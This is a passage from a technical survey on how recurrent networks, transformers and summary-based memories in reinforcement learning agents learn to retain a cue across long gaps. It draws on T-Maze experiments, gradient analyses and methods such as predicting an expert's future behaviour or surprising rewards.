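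$$c = \alpha v_s + (1-\alpha)\,\bar v, \qquad \frac{\partial c}{\partial v_s} = \alpha I, \qquad \frac{\partial c}{\partial e_s} = \alpha(1-\alpha)(v_s - \bar v).$$

The length of the gap affects these derivatives only through $\alpha$. If an untrained network spreads its attention evenly over 1,500 steps, $\alpha$ is 1/1,500, or about 0.0007. In an LSTM, the corresponding factor after 1,500 steps is about $3 \times 10^{-452}$ with a forget gate of 0.5, and $3 \times 10^{-7}$ with a gate of 0.99.

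The transformer's training signal is therefore weak at first, but it shrinks in inverse proportion to the gap instead of exponentially. It also gets stronger during learning, because the factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ rises from 0.0007 to 0.25 by the time the sign has half of the attention. The readout receives some of the sign from the start, since even an evenly spread average contains 1/1,500 of it.

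Whether the readout can use such a faint trace depends on the other 1,499 steps. In a plain corridor, those steps look the same in every episode, so only the sign changes the average. If every step carried random noise as large as the sign, the noise in the average would be about $1/\sqrt{1500}$, or 0.026, almost 40 times the sign's contribution. An agent that is still exploring can create such noise itself, since the network's input often includes the agent's past actions.

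Attention also has drawbacks that a recurrent network avoids. The window has to cover the longest gap, so someone has to know that gap in advance or make the window as long as the episode. If the window covers the whole episode, storage grows with every step. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small three-layer transformer adds about 6 KB of keys and values per step, which comes to 24.6 MB after 4,000 steps and about 5 GB after a day of control at ten decisions per second. The paper's GRU needs 3.1 KB however long it runs.

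Computation grows too, because attention compares each new step with all the stored ones. Doubling the length of an episode roughly quadruples the total computation for attention. This is manageable at the scale of a T-Maze. Ni and colleagues needed about six days on one GPU to train a transformer on their 1,500-step maze, and about four days for an LSTM.

### Ten seeds on two mazes

Ni and colleagues (2023) ran the experiments that are still the usual reference point for comparing the two kinds of network. They put either an LSTM or a small GPT-2-style transformer into otherwise similar agents. They gave both networks a hidden size of 128 and tried one, two and four layers of each. In the mazes, both networks trained on whole episodes, so truncation can't explain any failures there. Each result is an average over ten seeds.

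In the T-Mazes, the agents learned with double Q-learning (DDQN), which corrects Q-learning's tendency to overestimate values. They began by acting entirely at random, and the rate of random actions fell to $1/T$ over the first tenth of training. At that rate, about 37% of episodes contain no random actions, however long the maze is. Ni and colleagues call this low rate critical because one wasted step ruins an episode.

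In the Passive T-Maze, which tests memory alone, the transformer solved every length from 50 to 1,500 steps. The LSTM started to fail at 250 steps, where its average return fell below the memoryless baseline of 0.5. Forgetting the sign can't explain a score that low, so some LSTM agents must also have failed to walk reliably. The gap between the networks therefore reflects how stably each one trains as well as how long it remembers. The LSTM settings that Ni and colleagues list include its size and depth, but not slower initial gates or the other methods that have helped recurrent networks remember across long gaps.

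The transformer's advantage almost disappeared in Passive Visual Match, a task with image observations. The agent sees a colour, collects apples for a while, and then has to choose the square of that colour from three. Beyond a memory length of 120, the transformer chose correctly slightly more often than the LSTM, but both were close to the one in three expected from guessing. (At a length of 1,000, about 30% of the LSTM runs broke down numerically, and the plots leave these out.) The transformer did collect many more apples, which bring immediate reward. The longer the episode, the smaller the share of the total reward that depends on the colour, so a direct path to the cue doesn't help much.

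### One step to the left

In the Active T-Maze, the agent must first step away from the goal to read the sign. Both networks failed this task at a length of 250. The transformer could remember a sign for that long, and its return was above zero, so it was also reaching the junction. Ni and colleagues conclude that credit assignment was the bottleneck.

Attention connects the junction directly to the sign inside the network, but DDQN still has to pass the final reward back to the first move through a chain of value estimates, one for each step. Discounting shrinks the reward's effect on the early estimates. Reading the sign raises the final reward by 0.5 on average. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Ni and colleagues used, this is worth about 0.18 at the first step of a 100-step maze, but only 0.04 at the first step of a 250-step maze. In the Passive maze, the reward follows the turn immediately,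 so discounting doesn't reduce the difference in value between a correct and an incorrect turn. Ni and colleagues used the same discount throughout, so we can't tell from their results how much of the failure it caused.

At moderate lengths of around 100 steps, the transformer did better than the LSTM in the Active maze too. A second layer helped the transformer considerably, but four layers did no better than two, and sometimes did worse. Extra layers helped the LSTM little. The results were similar in Key-to-Door, where the agent has to pick up a key long before it needs it. More layers helped up to a length of 120, but both networks had low success rates at 250.

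When the task needs only a short memory, the transformer can be the worse choice. Ni and colleagues tested a transformer and an LSTM on simulated robots in the PyBullet physics engine, hiding either the positions or the velocities. A few recent steps are enough to estimate the hidden values. In 1.5 million steps of training, the transformer learned more slowly than the LSTM on most of these tasks. Morad and colleagues had found the same with a GRU across the POPGym tasks.

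### A direct path without attention

If the transformer wins on the Passive maze because of its direct path to the cue, then other networks with a direct path should do well too. Hwang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *MATE*, tested a very simple one. Their memory is a plain sum,

$$m_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} E(x_i) = m_{t-1} + E(x_t),$$

where $x_i$ is a transition (a state, an action, a reward and the next state) and $E$ is a small trained network. This is a linear recurrence with its retention factor fixed at exactly 1. Nothing fades, the derivative of $m_t$ with respect to any past embedding is the identity matrix, and storage never grows. Before the agent uses the sum, it adds a learned offset and scales the result to a fixed length. The sign's share therefore still shrinks during a long walk unless $E$ learns to output almost nothing in the corridor.

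A sum ignores order, and for some problems that loses nothing. Suppose that the hidden information $c$ stays fixed for the whole episode and that the agent sees everything else. Then the belief about it is

$$p(c \mid x_{1:t}) \;\propto\; p(c) \prod_{i=1}^{t} p(s_i, r_{i-1} \mid s_{i-1}, a_{i-1}, c),$$

and a product doesn't depend on the order of its factors. Hwang and colleagues prove that a sum of $2nT+1$ numbers can preserve the whole unordered collection of transitions, where $n$ is the number of values in each transition. For 600 steps this is at least 1,201 numbers. Their maze agents used 128, which is outside the guarantee but far more than one bit requires. The method doesn't suit tasks where a new cue cancels an old one, since the sum doesn't record which came last.

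On Passive T-Mazes of 200 to 600 steps, both MATE and a GPT-2 transformer reached the best possible return at every length, while an LSTM got worse as the maze grew. This supports the idea that the direct path matters more than attention itself.

The ranking in the Active maze differed from what Ni and colleagues' results would suggest. MATE again did well at every length. The LSTM matched it up to 400 steps and declined only at 600. The transformer earned less than it had in the Passive maze. So 250 steps isn't a fixed limit for LSTMs on this kind of task.

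But the two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. Hwang and colleagues trained for 80,000 episodes, while Ni and colleagues list 4,000 for the Active maze. Hwang and colleagues also let their agents see their coordinates in the maze, which makes walking easier to learn. They changed the penalty, showed a false sign at the start and blocked the first step towards the junction. They report the better of two runs instead of an average over ten, which favours a network that succeeds only sometimes. Their transformer had one layer, although Ni and colleagues had found that two worked better in the Active maze.

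### Summaries instead of a full history

Some designs attend directly to recent steps and compress older ones. They divide the history into segments, and at the end of each segment the transformer writes a few summary vectors, or tokens, that later segments can attend to. The designs differ in what they do with old summaries.

*Memo* (Gupta, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) keeps the summaries of all segments. A decision can then attend directly to the summary of the segment that contained the cue, so the gradient passes through one compression step and one lookup, however long the gap between cue and decision. The paper compares this with a version that carries only the newest summary forward, like a recurrent network that updates once per segment. In that version, information about the cue has to be preserved through every later update.

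The main test was a navigation task in which a simulated robot looks for one object after another in the same house. Memo wrote 32 summary tokens for every 256 steps. Its success rate was 7.5% higher than that of a transformer with the full history, and it attended to about an eighth as many tokens. The version with a single carried summary was about 5% behind Memo, and enlarging that summary to 128 tokens made training unstable. In Dark Key-to-Door, where an agent repeatedly searches a room for an invisible key and door that stay in place, both versions eventually matched the full-history transformer, but Memo did so more than 10 million steps sooner.

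Wang, Xue and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about which summaries to keep. Their agent, Recurrent Summary Memory, stores up to 32 recent steps in full, along with four summary tokens that it replaces after every segment. Information from a sign at the start of a 128-cell corridor therefore has to last through four replacements instead of 128 recurrent updates. The researchers compared this agent with a GRU, a full-history transformer and Memo, using the same learning algorithm and three seeds for each.

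All four solved the 128-cell Passive T-Maze every time. That fits Ni and colleagues' results, in which the LSTM coped with lengths below 250. Training also mixed corridors of 32 to 256 cells, so the agents could learn on short gaps first. Differences appeared on two other tasks, when Wang, Xue and colleagues let agents trained on episodes of up to 500 steps continue for 4,000:

| Memory | T-Maze success | Dark Key-to-Door: doors in 500-step task | Dark Key-to-Door: doors in last 500 of 4,000 steps | MazeRunner: goals in last 500 of 4,000 steps | Storage after 4,000 steps |
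|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-history transformer | 1.000 | 27.4 | 28.2 | 0.8 | 24.58 MB |
| GRU | 1.000 | 29.6 | 40.6 | 19.1 | 3.1 KB |
| Memo | 1.000 | 29.6 | 10.6 | 1.8 | 3.24 MB |
| Recurrent Summary Memory | 1.000 | 29.1 | 46.0 | 26.6 | 249.9 KB |

In MazeRunner, the agent has to reach three goals in a hidden maze with scrambled controls. At the usual length of up to 500 steps, the full-history transformer reached 74% of the goals and the GRU reached 64%. In the long runs of 4,000 steps, where the agent repeats the same maze, the transformer reached almost none.

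The long runs test whether a memory keeps working on runs much longer than those in training, rather than whether it can carry information across a gap. Memo and the full-history transformer seem to fail for different reasons. When Wang, Xue and colleagues erased Memo's memory at the start of every attempt in MazeRunner, it reached 22.2 goals in the last 500 steps instead of 1.8, so the accumulated summaries were hurting its performance. Erasing the full-history transformer's memory made almost no difference (0.7 goals against 0.8), so something other than the stored history must contribute to its failure.

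These results don't show that replacing summaries is better in general. Gupta and colleagues also tested Memo at about eight times its training length (32,000 steps instead of 4,096), and it declined far less there. It improved until about 10,000 steps and then lost some of the gain. The Memo agent in the table was adapted to a different network and learning algorithm and trained on much shorter episodes.

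The two groups also tested how far the gradient needs to travel through the summaries. Gupta and colleagues started from a transformer they had already trained on shorter histories. Letting gradients reach only the two preceding segments worked much worse at first than letting them reach all segments, but by 16,000 steps of testing the two versions had converged. Wang, Xue and colleagues cut the gradient at every segment boundary in CountRecall, a card-counting task from POPGym. Accuracy fell from 0.989 to 0.914, compared with 0.680 when no summary was carried over. The agent thus got most of the benefit of the summaries even though gradients from later decisions could not affect what it stored. The frozen recurrent networks similarly kept the cue without being trained to.

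### Gaps longer than the window

Waide and Lieck (2026), in *Decision Titan*, went further and let no gradient pass between segments at all. They added a store to a transformer with a short window. The store is a small neural network $f$ whose weights $w$ change during the episode, so that it learns to output each value $v_t$ when given the matching key $k_t$:

$$s_t = \mu_t s_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla_w \lVert f_w(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2, \qquad w_t = (1-\phi_t)\, w_{t-1} + s_t.$$

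The network sets how strongly to write ($\eta_t$), how quickly to forget ($\phi_t$) and how much of the previous update $s_{t-1}$ to carry over as momentum ($\mu_t$). It recalls something by passing a query through $f$.

In X-Maze, the task used to test this, the agent sees a list of up to ten instructions, waits, and then has to repeat them in order, without moving through a maze. The system learned to bridge gaps 20 times as long as its context window. These gaps are short in absolute terms, because the window was about five steps and the longest waits in training were 100. The agent learned by imitating 10,000 episodes from a perfect hand-written policy rather than by trial and error, so it didn't have to find out from reward what to remember.

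No gradient connects the instructions to the moment of recall, so training can't directly teach the store to keep them. Waide and Lieck argue that learning starts by chance, when the store happens to preserve a usable trace and the rest of the network begins to read it. The learning curves fit this account, since each run stayed at the level of guessing for some time and then suddenly rose to a perfect score. Running several stores in parallel makes a usable trace more likely. With waits of 11 to 15 steps, one store needed on average 57% of the training period to reach a perfect score, and four stores needed 35%. Momentum had an even larger effect. All runs with momentum succeeded for waits of about 50 steps and 40% did for waits of about 100, while none succeeded without it in the same training time.

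X-Maze also shows that a lookup depends heavily on having a cue to search by. The agent made no mistakes when the environment showed a number with each instruction and showed that number again when it was time to repeat the instruction. When the environment gave only one signal to start repeating, the agent got more than half of the instructions wrong, even though the wait was at most ten steps. The T-Maze avoids this difficulty because it has only one sign to find, and that sign looks different from everything else.

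### When a transformer fails on a short corridor

A transformer can fail a memory task in a short corridor, even though one has solved a 1,500-step maze. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026), a transformer called GTrXL turned the correct way in 50% of episodes in a five-cell corridor and 43% in a ten-cell one. An LSTM trained with PPO succeeded every time in both.

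GTrXL was designed specifically to make transformers trainable in reinforcement learning. Parisotto, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning*, had found that the standard transformer often did no better than a random policy, and they made two changes to it. They moved layer normalisation, an operation that rescales the numbers in each layer, so that it applies only to the inputs of the attention and feedforward parts. This leaves a path along which the current observation can pass through all the layers unaltered. They also replaced the simple addition that normally combines a part's input $x$ with its output $y$ by a gate like the one in a GRU:

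$$g(x,y) = (1-z)\odot x + z \odot \hat h(x,y), \qquad z = \sigma(Wy + Ux - b).$$

A positive $b$ keeps $z$ small at first; with $b = 2$, $z$ starts near 0.12. So the untrained agent acts almost entirely on the current observation, and can learn simple reactions before it learns to use its memory.

GTrXL stores the past 512 steps at each layer and passes no gradient into them during training. With 12 layers, information can reach a decision from up to 6,144 steps earlier. Parisotto and colleagues trained GTrXL and a three-layer LSTM for 10 billion steps on DMLab-30, a set of thirty 3D game levels. GTrXL clearly outscored the LSTM, especially on the levels that need memory. It also did much better on Numpad, where a robot has to discover a sequence of pads and repeat it.

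GTrXL can learn to use memory, and the short corridors don't strain its capacity, so the problem must lie in training. Shchendrigin and colleagues note that the model's context was longer than the episode. If attention were spread evenly over a five-cell corridor, the sign would start with about a sixth of the weight.

The average of 50% may also hide differences between runs. The paper describes ten runs per setting, but ten success rates between 0 and 1 cannot produce a standard error as large as the reported 0.19. The average probably comes from fewer runs, some well above chance and some well below. The ten-cell result has a standard error of 0.01, so it looks like a consistent failure.

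Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that GTrXL becomes unstable when rewards are sparse. They point to a simple grid task with frequent rewards and penalties, where GTrXL always succeeded and the LSTM succeeded only about half the time. But that task differs from the corridor in many other ways, and they didn't vary the rewards while keeping the maze the same. Sparse reward also can't be the whole explanation. Ni and colleagues' longest maze gives a memory-dependent reward once in 1,500 steps, while the short corridors give one every few steps, and both mazes penalise an agent that doesn't keep moving forward. When Shchendrigin and colleagues joined several five-cell corridors, each with a new sign, GTrXL did about as well as guessing with three or five corridors, but with ten it completed them all in 61% of episodes. If the number of rewards were decisive, performance should change more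 steadily as corridors are added.

Caching is another possible cause, because no gradient reaches the stored steps. Gupta and colleagues argue that this limits the learning of long dependencies, but the argument is less convincing for a corridor of five cells. Even if the sign lies in the cached part, training still updates the weights that turn stored vectors into keys and values, and the network only has to tell two signs apart. The lookup would fail only if the stored vectors for the two signs were almost identical.

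There is better evidence for the learning algorithm, though it comes from a different transformer. In preliminary runs on the T-Mazes, Ni and colleagues found that DDQN outperformed SAC-Discrete, an actor-critic method that encourages random actions. DDQN also let them reduce random actions to a rate that suits the length of the maze. Actor-critic methods can also have a problem when the policy and the value function share one transformer. The policy's update is meant to find actions with high estimated values, but it can also change the shared transformer in a way that raises the estimates for the same actions. Ni and colleagues derived the extra gradient terms that cause this and removed them by freezing the value function during the policy's update.

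Depth and gating may also contribute. Ni and colleagues' transformer had a single layer in the Passive maze, which worked better than two or four, while Parisotto and colleagues used 12. The GPT-2 design already has the rearranged normalisation, so the two transformers differ mainly in the gates, the cache and possibly the depth. Parisotto and colleagues showed that gates speed up learning on their own tasks. On a short corridor, however, gates that start nearly closed may also weaken the early signal from the sign, much as a slow input gate can in an LSTM. Training GTrXL on the ten-cell corridor with the gates initially open would be an easy way to test this guess.

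The experiments described here directly tested only three of these explanations (algorithm, depth and gating), and none of those tests used GTrXL on the short corridor. A fair test would start with Ni and colleagues' agent on that corridor and replace one component at a time until the agent fails.

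## Learning what to remember from reward

Slow gates, warm-up and attention all make it easier for a network to hold the cue across the gap. But the agent still has to learn from its rewards that the cue matters. This is hard because storing the cue doesn't increase reward until the readout uses it, and the readout can't use a cue that the network hasn't stored.

### Storing the cue and using it

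A model with two weights shows how serious this is. Let the cue $c$ be +1 or −1. The network stores $ac$, and every step of the gap multiplies the stored value by a retention factor $\lambda$, so $a\lambda^T c$ is left after $T$ steps. The readout multiplies this by a weight $w$ and picks the action that matches the cue with probability

$$J(a,w) = \sigma(w a \lambda^T).$$

If a match earns 1 and a mismatch 0, $J$ is also the expected reward. Its gradients are

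$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial a} = \sigma'(wa\lambda^T)\, w\lambda^T, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial w} = \sigma'(wa\lambda^T)\, a\lambda^T,$$

where $\sigma'$, the slope of the logistic function, is about 1/4 near zero. The gradient for storing is proportional to the readout weight, and the gradient for reading is proportional to the storage weight. With $a = w = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.99$, each is about 0.009 for a gap of 100 steps and 0.00016 for a gap of 500. At $a = w = 0$ both are exactly zero, and the agent goes on guessing. Training $\lambda$ as well doesn't help there, because its gradient contains both $a$ and $w$ as factors.

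The two weights increase each other's growth when they are away from zero, but they grow slowly. Suppose both start at 0.1 and the agent follows the exact gradient with a step size of 0.1. Both reach 1 after about 250 updates if the gap is 100 steps, and after about 14,000 if it is 500. If they start at 0.1 and −0.1 instead, the updates shrink both towards zero, where learning stops.

The dependence disappears if either half is already in place. With $a$ fixed at 1 and a gap of 100, the gradient for $w$ is about 0.09 even when $w$ is zero. This may be why agents with frozen recurrent networks or low-pass pools could learn from reward across long gaps.

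*How memory architecture affects learning in a simple POMDP* (Geiger, 2021) describes a related difficulty in agents whose policy also controls how their memory changes. Optimising such a policy is a non-convex problem, and training from random initial weights can go badly. Geiger compared two kinds of memory on a task where the agent has to work out which of two options is better. In one, the agent could freely choose the transitions between memory states. The other was a fixed record of the agent's last few actions and rewards. The fixed record could perform about as well, so an agent may lose little by giving up control over its memory on a task like this.

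### What reward adds to the problem

The two-weight model assumes that the agent always reaches the junction and knows the exact gradient. If the agent reaches the junction in only a fraction $p$ of episodes, both gradients shrink by a factor of $p$. Wandering also lengthens the gap. In Bakker's 70-cell corridor, a random walk lengthens it to about 9,900 steps, and $0.99^{9900}$ is about $10^{-43}$. Bakker's directed exploration helped with this.

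Walking also makes the gradient noisy. While the agent is still guessing at the junction, its reward varies at random between episodes. A policy-gradient update credits this random reward to every action in the episode, including the steps east. These contributions average out to zero over many episodes, but their sum gets noisier as the corridor gets longer. Suppose, for illustration, that each corridor action adds an independent random term with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the estimated gradient for $a$. At a gap of 100, the total noise is 0.1, about 11 times the true gradient, and the agent has to average about 120 episodes to bring the noise down to the size of the true gradient. At a gap of 500, it has to average about 1.9 million.

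An agent can avoid much of this noise by judging each step east against its own estimate of the next cell's value, rather than against the final reward. But an agent that guesses which way to turn expects the same return whichever sign it saw, so these targets contain no information about the sign. In the T-Maze, the same is true for an agent that always turns correctly. Only the error at the junction can teach the network to remember the sign. The value estimates can also converge to biased values when the agent can't see the full state, as standard value learning did in 1994 work by Singh and others, cited in *Beyond Sliding Windows* (Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues, 2025).

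Many value-learning agents have a further problem because they train repeatedly on old experience stored in a replay buffer. A recurrent agent can save its memory state along with each stretch of experience, but by the time it trains on that stretch, its weights have changed. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that a recurrent network can reliably update an old memory state only with the weights that produced it. Kapturowski and colleagues (2019) studied these stale states in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* and used experiments to derive a better training procedure. Their agent, R2D2, quadrupled the previous best score on a set of 57 Atari games.

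A common fix is to refresh the memory state before training by running the current network over some of the steps before the stretch. This works poorly when the gap is long. If the extra steps don't reach back to the sign, the refreshed state can contain information about the sign only if the old state did. Experience from before the agent learned to store the sign then trains the readout on memory states that lack this information, so the readout learns to guess.

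### How much the noise matters

In *AMRL*, Beck, Ciosek and colleagues (2020) used three versions of a 100-step T-Maze to isolate the effect of one kind of noise. In the simplest, the agent moves forward automatically, so its only decision is the turn, which earns a reward of 4 if correct and −3 if not. All the networks they tried solved this version within 50,000 steps, although an LSTM was among the slowest. When they added a meaningless random number, +1 or −1, to each observation, the LSTM failed completely.

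In the third version, the agent could move forward only by choosing the action that matched the random number. The best possible return was 13.9, and none of the standard networks got above 10.4. Guessing at the junction lowers the return by 3.5 on average, exactly the gap between those two figures, so the networks had apparently learned everything in the task except to remember the sign.

To find out why, Beck and colleagues gave untrained networks a single signal, followed either by zeros or by random inputs, and compared the sizes of the responses. In an LSTM, this signal-to-noise ratio fell roughly exponentially with time. The gradients were similar with and without noise, so vanishing gradients can't fully explain the failure.

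The AMRL network passes half of its LSTM's outputs through a running average or maximum over all steps so far. If the noise is independent across steps, the signal-to-noise ratio of an average falls only in inverse proportion to the number of steps. During training, AMRL passes gradients through the average or maximum without shrinking them. It learned the noisy maze almost as fast as the clean one.

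However, this noise was in the observations, so it could also make learning harder for a network that learns without reward. Noise also hardly affected Bakker's LSTM agent, which learned values with a different algorithm.

Newer evidence about noise in the training signal comes mostly from language models that learn to write notes for their own later use. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) expresses the variance of a policy gradient as the product of two factors, the average squared size of the policy's log-probability gradient and the variance of the estimated value after subtracting a baseline. Rare actions make the first factor large. When the policy takes an action that has a 1% probability, the gradient on that action's score in the output layer is 99 times as large as it would be for an action with a 99% probability. Randomness later in the episode makes the second factor large.

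In *From Player to Master* (2026), a model updates its notes between games. When the researchers rewarded each update with the total return from later games, training often collapsed. Training was much more stable when they used only the result of the next game, and they attribute the difference to randomness in the later games. But an agent rewarded this way can't learn to store information that becomes useful only after several games. In a T-Maze, the reward for the next step would be the same whether or not the agent stored the sign.

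*Learning What to Remember* (2026) keeps the later rewards but subtracts the benefit the old notes would have provided anyway. For a model that reads long documents in chunks, this reduced gradient variance by 24.9% (95% confidence interval 6.4% to 42.6%). The researchers measured the reduction before training and in a small subset of the model's weights, so it only modestly supports the idea that this noise is avoidable.

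Noise from walking can't be the only cause of unstable learning. Gupta and colleagues trained agents on a 10,000-step T-Maze where they could only move forward. Even so, the agent that carried a single summary from segment to segment never kept a perfect score for three checkpoints in a row.

### Long gaps are also hard without reward

Imitation learning removes most of these difficulties. The expert always reaches the junction, every step comes with the right answer, and the agent doesn't have to estimate any values. But learning to store information still depends on learning to use it, and vice versa. If the two-weight model learns to copy the right answer by maximising $\log J$, its gradients near zero are about twice as large as before, but they still vanish at $a = w = 0$.

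Li and colleagues found that imitation also becomes less reliable as the delay grows. Their agent's memory state was one of 16 discrete codes, and nothing else carried over between steps. They called a run sufficient if the code, together with the current observation, determined more than 90% of the required information at every step that needed it. On the memory chain, a run also had to answer correctly in at least 99% of episodes. The table gives the number of sufficient runs out of eight, first for plain imitation and then with an extra training signal about the expert's future behaviour:

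| Bits to remember | Delay 10 | Delay 30 | Delay 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, then 8 | 4, then 8 | 0, then 2 |
| 2 | 7, then 7 | 2, then 3 | 0, then 0 |
| 3 | 6, then 8 | 1, then 2 | 0, then 0 |

In 320 runs on the grasp-and-place task, the odds that a run was sufficient fell by about 14% with each extra step of delay. The runs also differed in other settings, so this figure only describes the pooled runs and doesn't isolate the effect of delay. With a gap of 20 steps, none of the eight runs was sufficient even after the training time was doubled. Starting from agents that had already trained on a gap of 6 steps made results slightly worse overall.

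Network size matters a lot on the Passive T-Maze. Plain imitation with the 16-code memory solved a 10-step corridor in one run of eight and a 50-step corridor in none. A GRU with 128 units solved corridors of up to 50 steps in every run and a 100-step corridor in seven of eight. GRUs with 4 or 8 units failed at 20 steps and above, so discrete codes can't fully explain the 16-code memory's poor results. But the small GRUs also had smaller input and output layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory size.

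Spare memory capacity also helped. One task required the agent to distinguish eight cases, so eight codes were enough in principle. None of 24 runs succeeded with eight codes, but 15 succeeded with 16 codes and 23 with 24 codes. A network may therefore need more capacity to learn a memory than to hold it.

These results show that long gaps are hard even without reward. Li and colleagues didn't train the same networks from reward on the same tasks, so we can't tell how much harder learning from reward makes them.

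### Predicting the expert's future behaviour

The extra training signal in the table makes the network use the cue long before the decision. At each step, Li and colleagues pick a random later step, and an added part of the network predicts the expert's action at that later step from the current observation and memory state. On the memory chain and the T-Maze, the target is the action the expert actually took. On the grasp-and-place task, the target comes from a transformer that takes the whole history so far as input and was trained on the same demonstrations to forecast the expert's actions. The signal on that task has full weight for the first 60% of training and fades to zero by 80%. After training, the researchers discard the added part and, on the grasp-and-place task, the forecasting transformer.

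Just after seeing the sign, the network has to predict the turn at the junction, so the gradient from that prediction's error travels back one step instead of 500. In the two-weight model, this raises the gradient for storing the sign from 0.00016 to about 0.025. Predictions from later steps then train the network to keep the sign in memory.

Li and colleagues tested one fixed configuration on five versions of the grasp-and-place task, with eight runs of each. Thirty-six of the 40 runs were sufficient, and the average success rate on the whole task ranged from 79% to 99% across the versions. Without the signal, even the best variant was sufficient in at most three of eight runs on any version.

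They also tried a more obvious kind of help, training the agent to copy the internal state of a transformer that already performed the task. Only 3 of 40 runs were sufficient. A transformer can look up a cue when the task requires it, so its state during the wait doesn't have to contain the cue. The agent can therefore copy that state well and still not learn to remember the cue.

The method tolerates somewhat imprecise forecasts but not systematically wrong ones. A version that predicts only the first grasp and the first placement worked in all eight runs with a forecaster trained for 100 steps instead of the usual 3,000, and in four of eight with one trained for only 30. When the researchers replaced the forecasts in 5% of training episodes with forecasts for a different set of cues, only two of eight runs worked, and at 10% none did.

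Very long gaps remain a problem. With the extra signal, the 16-code agent solved the 50-step Passive T-Maze in five of eight runs and the 100-step one in none. The GRU with 128 units did better without it. The method also has trouble when the right action depends on something the agent hasn't seen yet. Suppose the sign shows a colour and the two arms of the junction have coloured doors in random order. The colour alone doesn't predict a left or right turn, so this signal doesn't train the network to store it. The signal can also make the agent keep information it doesn't need, and, like all imitation, it requires an expert.

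In the weighing task, the robot arm has to remember an object's mass until it grasps the object again. The extra signal produced sufficient memories in only two of eight runs after a short gap and in none after a long one. In the failed runs Li and colleagues examined, the memory was already incomplete when the gap began, so the agents had failed to store the mass rather than forgotten it during the gap. A version that predicted only the important actions, starting from the first step, produced sufficient memories in all eight runs after the short gap and seven after the long one. But those agents chose the correct side only about 30% of the time, little better than the 25% expected from guessing, because they weighed the object too imprecisely. When a scripted expert did the weighing, they chose correctly 99% of the time after the short gap and 93% after the long one.

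### Predicting surprising rewards

An agent with no expert to learn from can learn what to remember by predicting its own future rewards. *Explain My Surprise* (Sorokin, Buzun and colleagues, 2022) introduces MemUP, a method based on the idea that most steps don't need long-term memory, and that the ones that do are hard to predict from the current observation.

An added network first learns to predict the distribution of returns from each observation alone. For each step $t$, MemUP then selects a small set $U_t$ of later steps where this distribution is most uncertain, and trains the memory state $h_t$ to help predict what happens there:

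$$\min \sum_{k \in U_t} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(y_k \mid h_t, x_k)\right].$$

Here $x_k$ is the input at step $k$, $y_k$ is the return from that step, and $q$ is the predictor. The information that the memory provides about the outcome is

$$I(y_k; h_t \mid x_k) = \mathbb{H}[y_k \mid x_k] - \mathbb{H}[y_k \mid h_t, x_k].$$

The first term doesn't depend on the memory, so better predictions mean a more informative memory.

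In the T-Maze, the uncertain step is the junction. MemUP connects the junction directly to the memory state at every earlier step, skipping the corridor in between. The error at the junction trains the network to store the sign when it appears, and to keep the contents of the previous memory state at each corridor step. This splits one long problem into a series of one-step problems, so the method can work without any backpropagation through time.

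Sorokin and colleagues trained the memory on episodes from a random policy, froze it, and only then trained the agent to act, so the policy starts with a memory that already holds the cue. They used Beck and colleagues' noisy maze, in which the agent can only move forward, with corridors of 1,000 to 1,009 steps. The MemUP agent learned almost as soon as policy training began. Neither an LSTM trained with PPO nor AMRL learned the task, even with backpropagation over 1,000 steps. That comparison isn't quite fair, because 1,000 steps are slightly too few to include both the sign and the turn. In another experiment, MemUP worked with corridors of up to 20,000 steps.

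When Sorokin and colleagues selected later steps at random, the memory learned a 100-step corridor if they backpropagated over at least 50 steps, but it usually failed to learn a 1,000-step corridor. When they selected uncertain steps instead, it learned both corridors, even with backpropagation over a single step.

MemUP also worked in a version of the video game Doom, where the agent has to collect items of one colour and avoid those of another. A column shows which colour to collect, but only for the first 45 steps of an episode that can last 1,050. MemUP agents learned to survive to the end, while recurrent agents trained over 8 or 128 steps did no better than random ones. A transformer that attended to 100 steps did slightly better than MemUP.

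Some outcomes stay uncertain no matter what the agent remembers. Sorokin and colleagues tested the effect of such outcomes by adding to the maze up to 19 points where the reward was purely random. With 19 such points and one selected step, no run learned the task within 45,000 updates. Selecting two or three steps let most runs succeed but required more computation.

Pre-training on random behaviour is another limitation. It works in a maze where the agent can only walk forward, because every episode ends with an informative reward. In a maze where a random agent hardly ever reaches the junction, there would be almost no informative rewards to predict.

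*CMI-Mem* (2026), a language-model method, uses a similar signal alongside the task's own reward. It rewards each memory update for the information it provides, but the researchers found they still needed the reward for correct answers to keep the notes useful for the task.

### Choosing what to keep as an action

An agent can also learn what to remember the way it learns to move, by treating changes to its memory as actions. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999) gave an agent bits that it could read along with each observation and change at each step. With enough bits, the best policy that uses only the current observation and the bits is also the best policy overall. But learning to use these bits is hard. In *The act of remembering*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) report that earlier attempts with binary memory worked poorly in practice,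 and that they got better results with other forms of memory.

Learning to use a memory bit is difficult because the agent has to give the bit its meaning. It must learn both to set the bit when it sees a north sign and to turn north when the bit is set, and neither habit increases reward without the other. In December 2025, Nangue Tasse and colleagues proposed adaptive stacking, a method that stores whole observations instead. The agent has room for $k$ observations, and at each step it chooses both an ordinary action and which stored observation to drop to make room for the next one. A stored sign is an exact copy, so it doesn't fade, and the agent doesn't have to invent a code for it.

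The T-Maze needs only two memory slots, one for the sign and one for the current observation. Agents with this memory trained with PPO for a million steps on a maze of length 16. When tested on a maze of length 1,000,000, they turned correctly every time, whether the network that read the memory was feedforward, recurrent or a transformer. Agents with a window of the last 16 observations learned the short maze but failed on the long one.

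This result shows striking retention, but the agents learned from reward over only 16 steps. All the corridor cells look alike, so the two slots contain the same thing in every cell, and an agent that learns to keep the sign in memory at one cell will keep it at every other.

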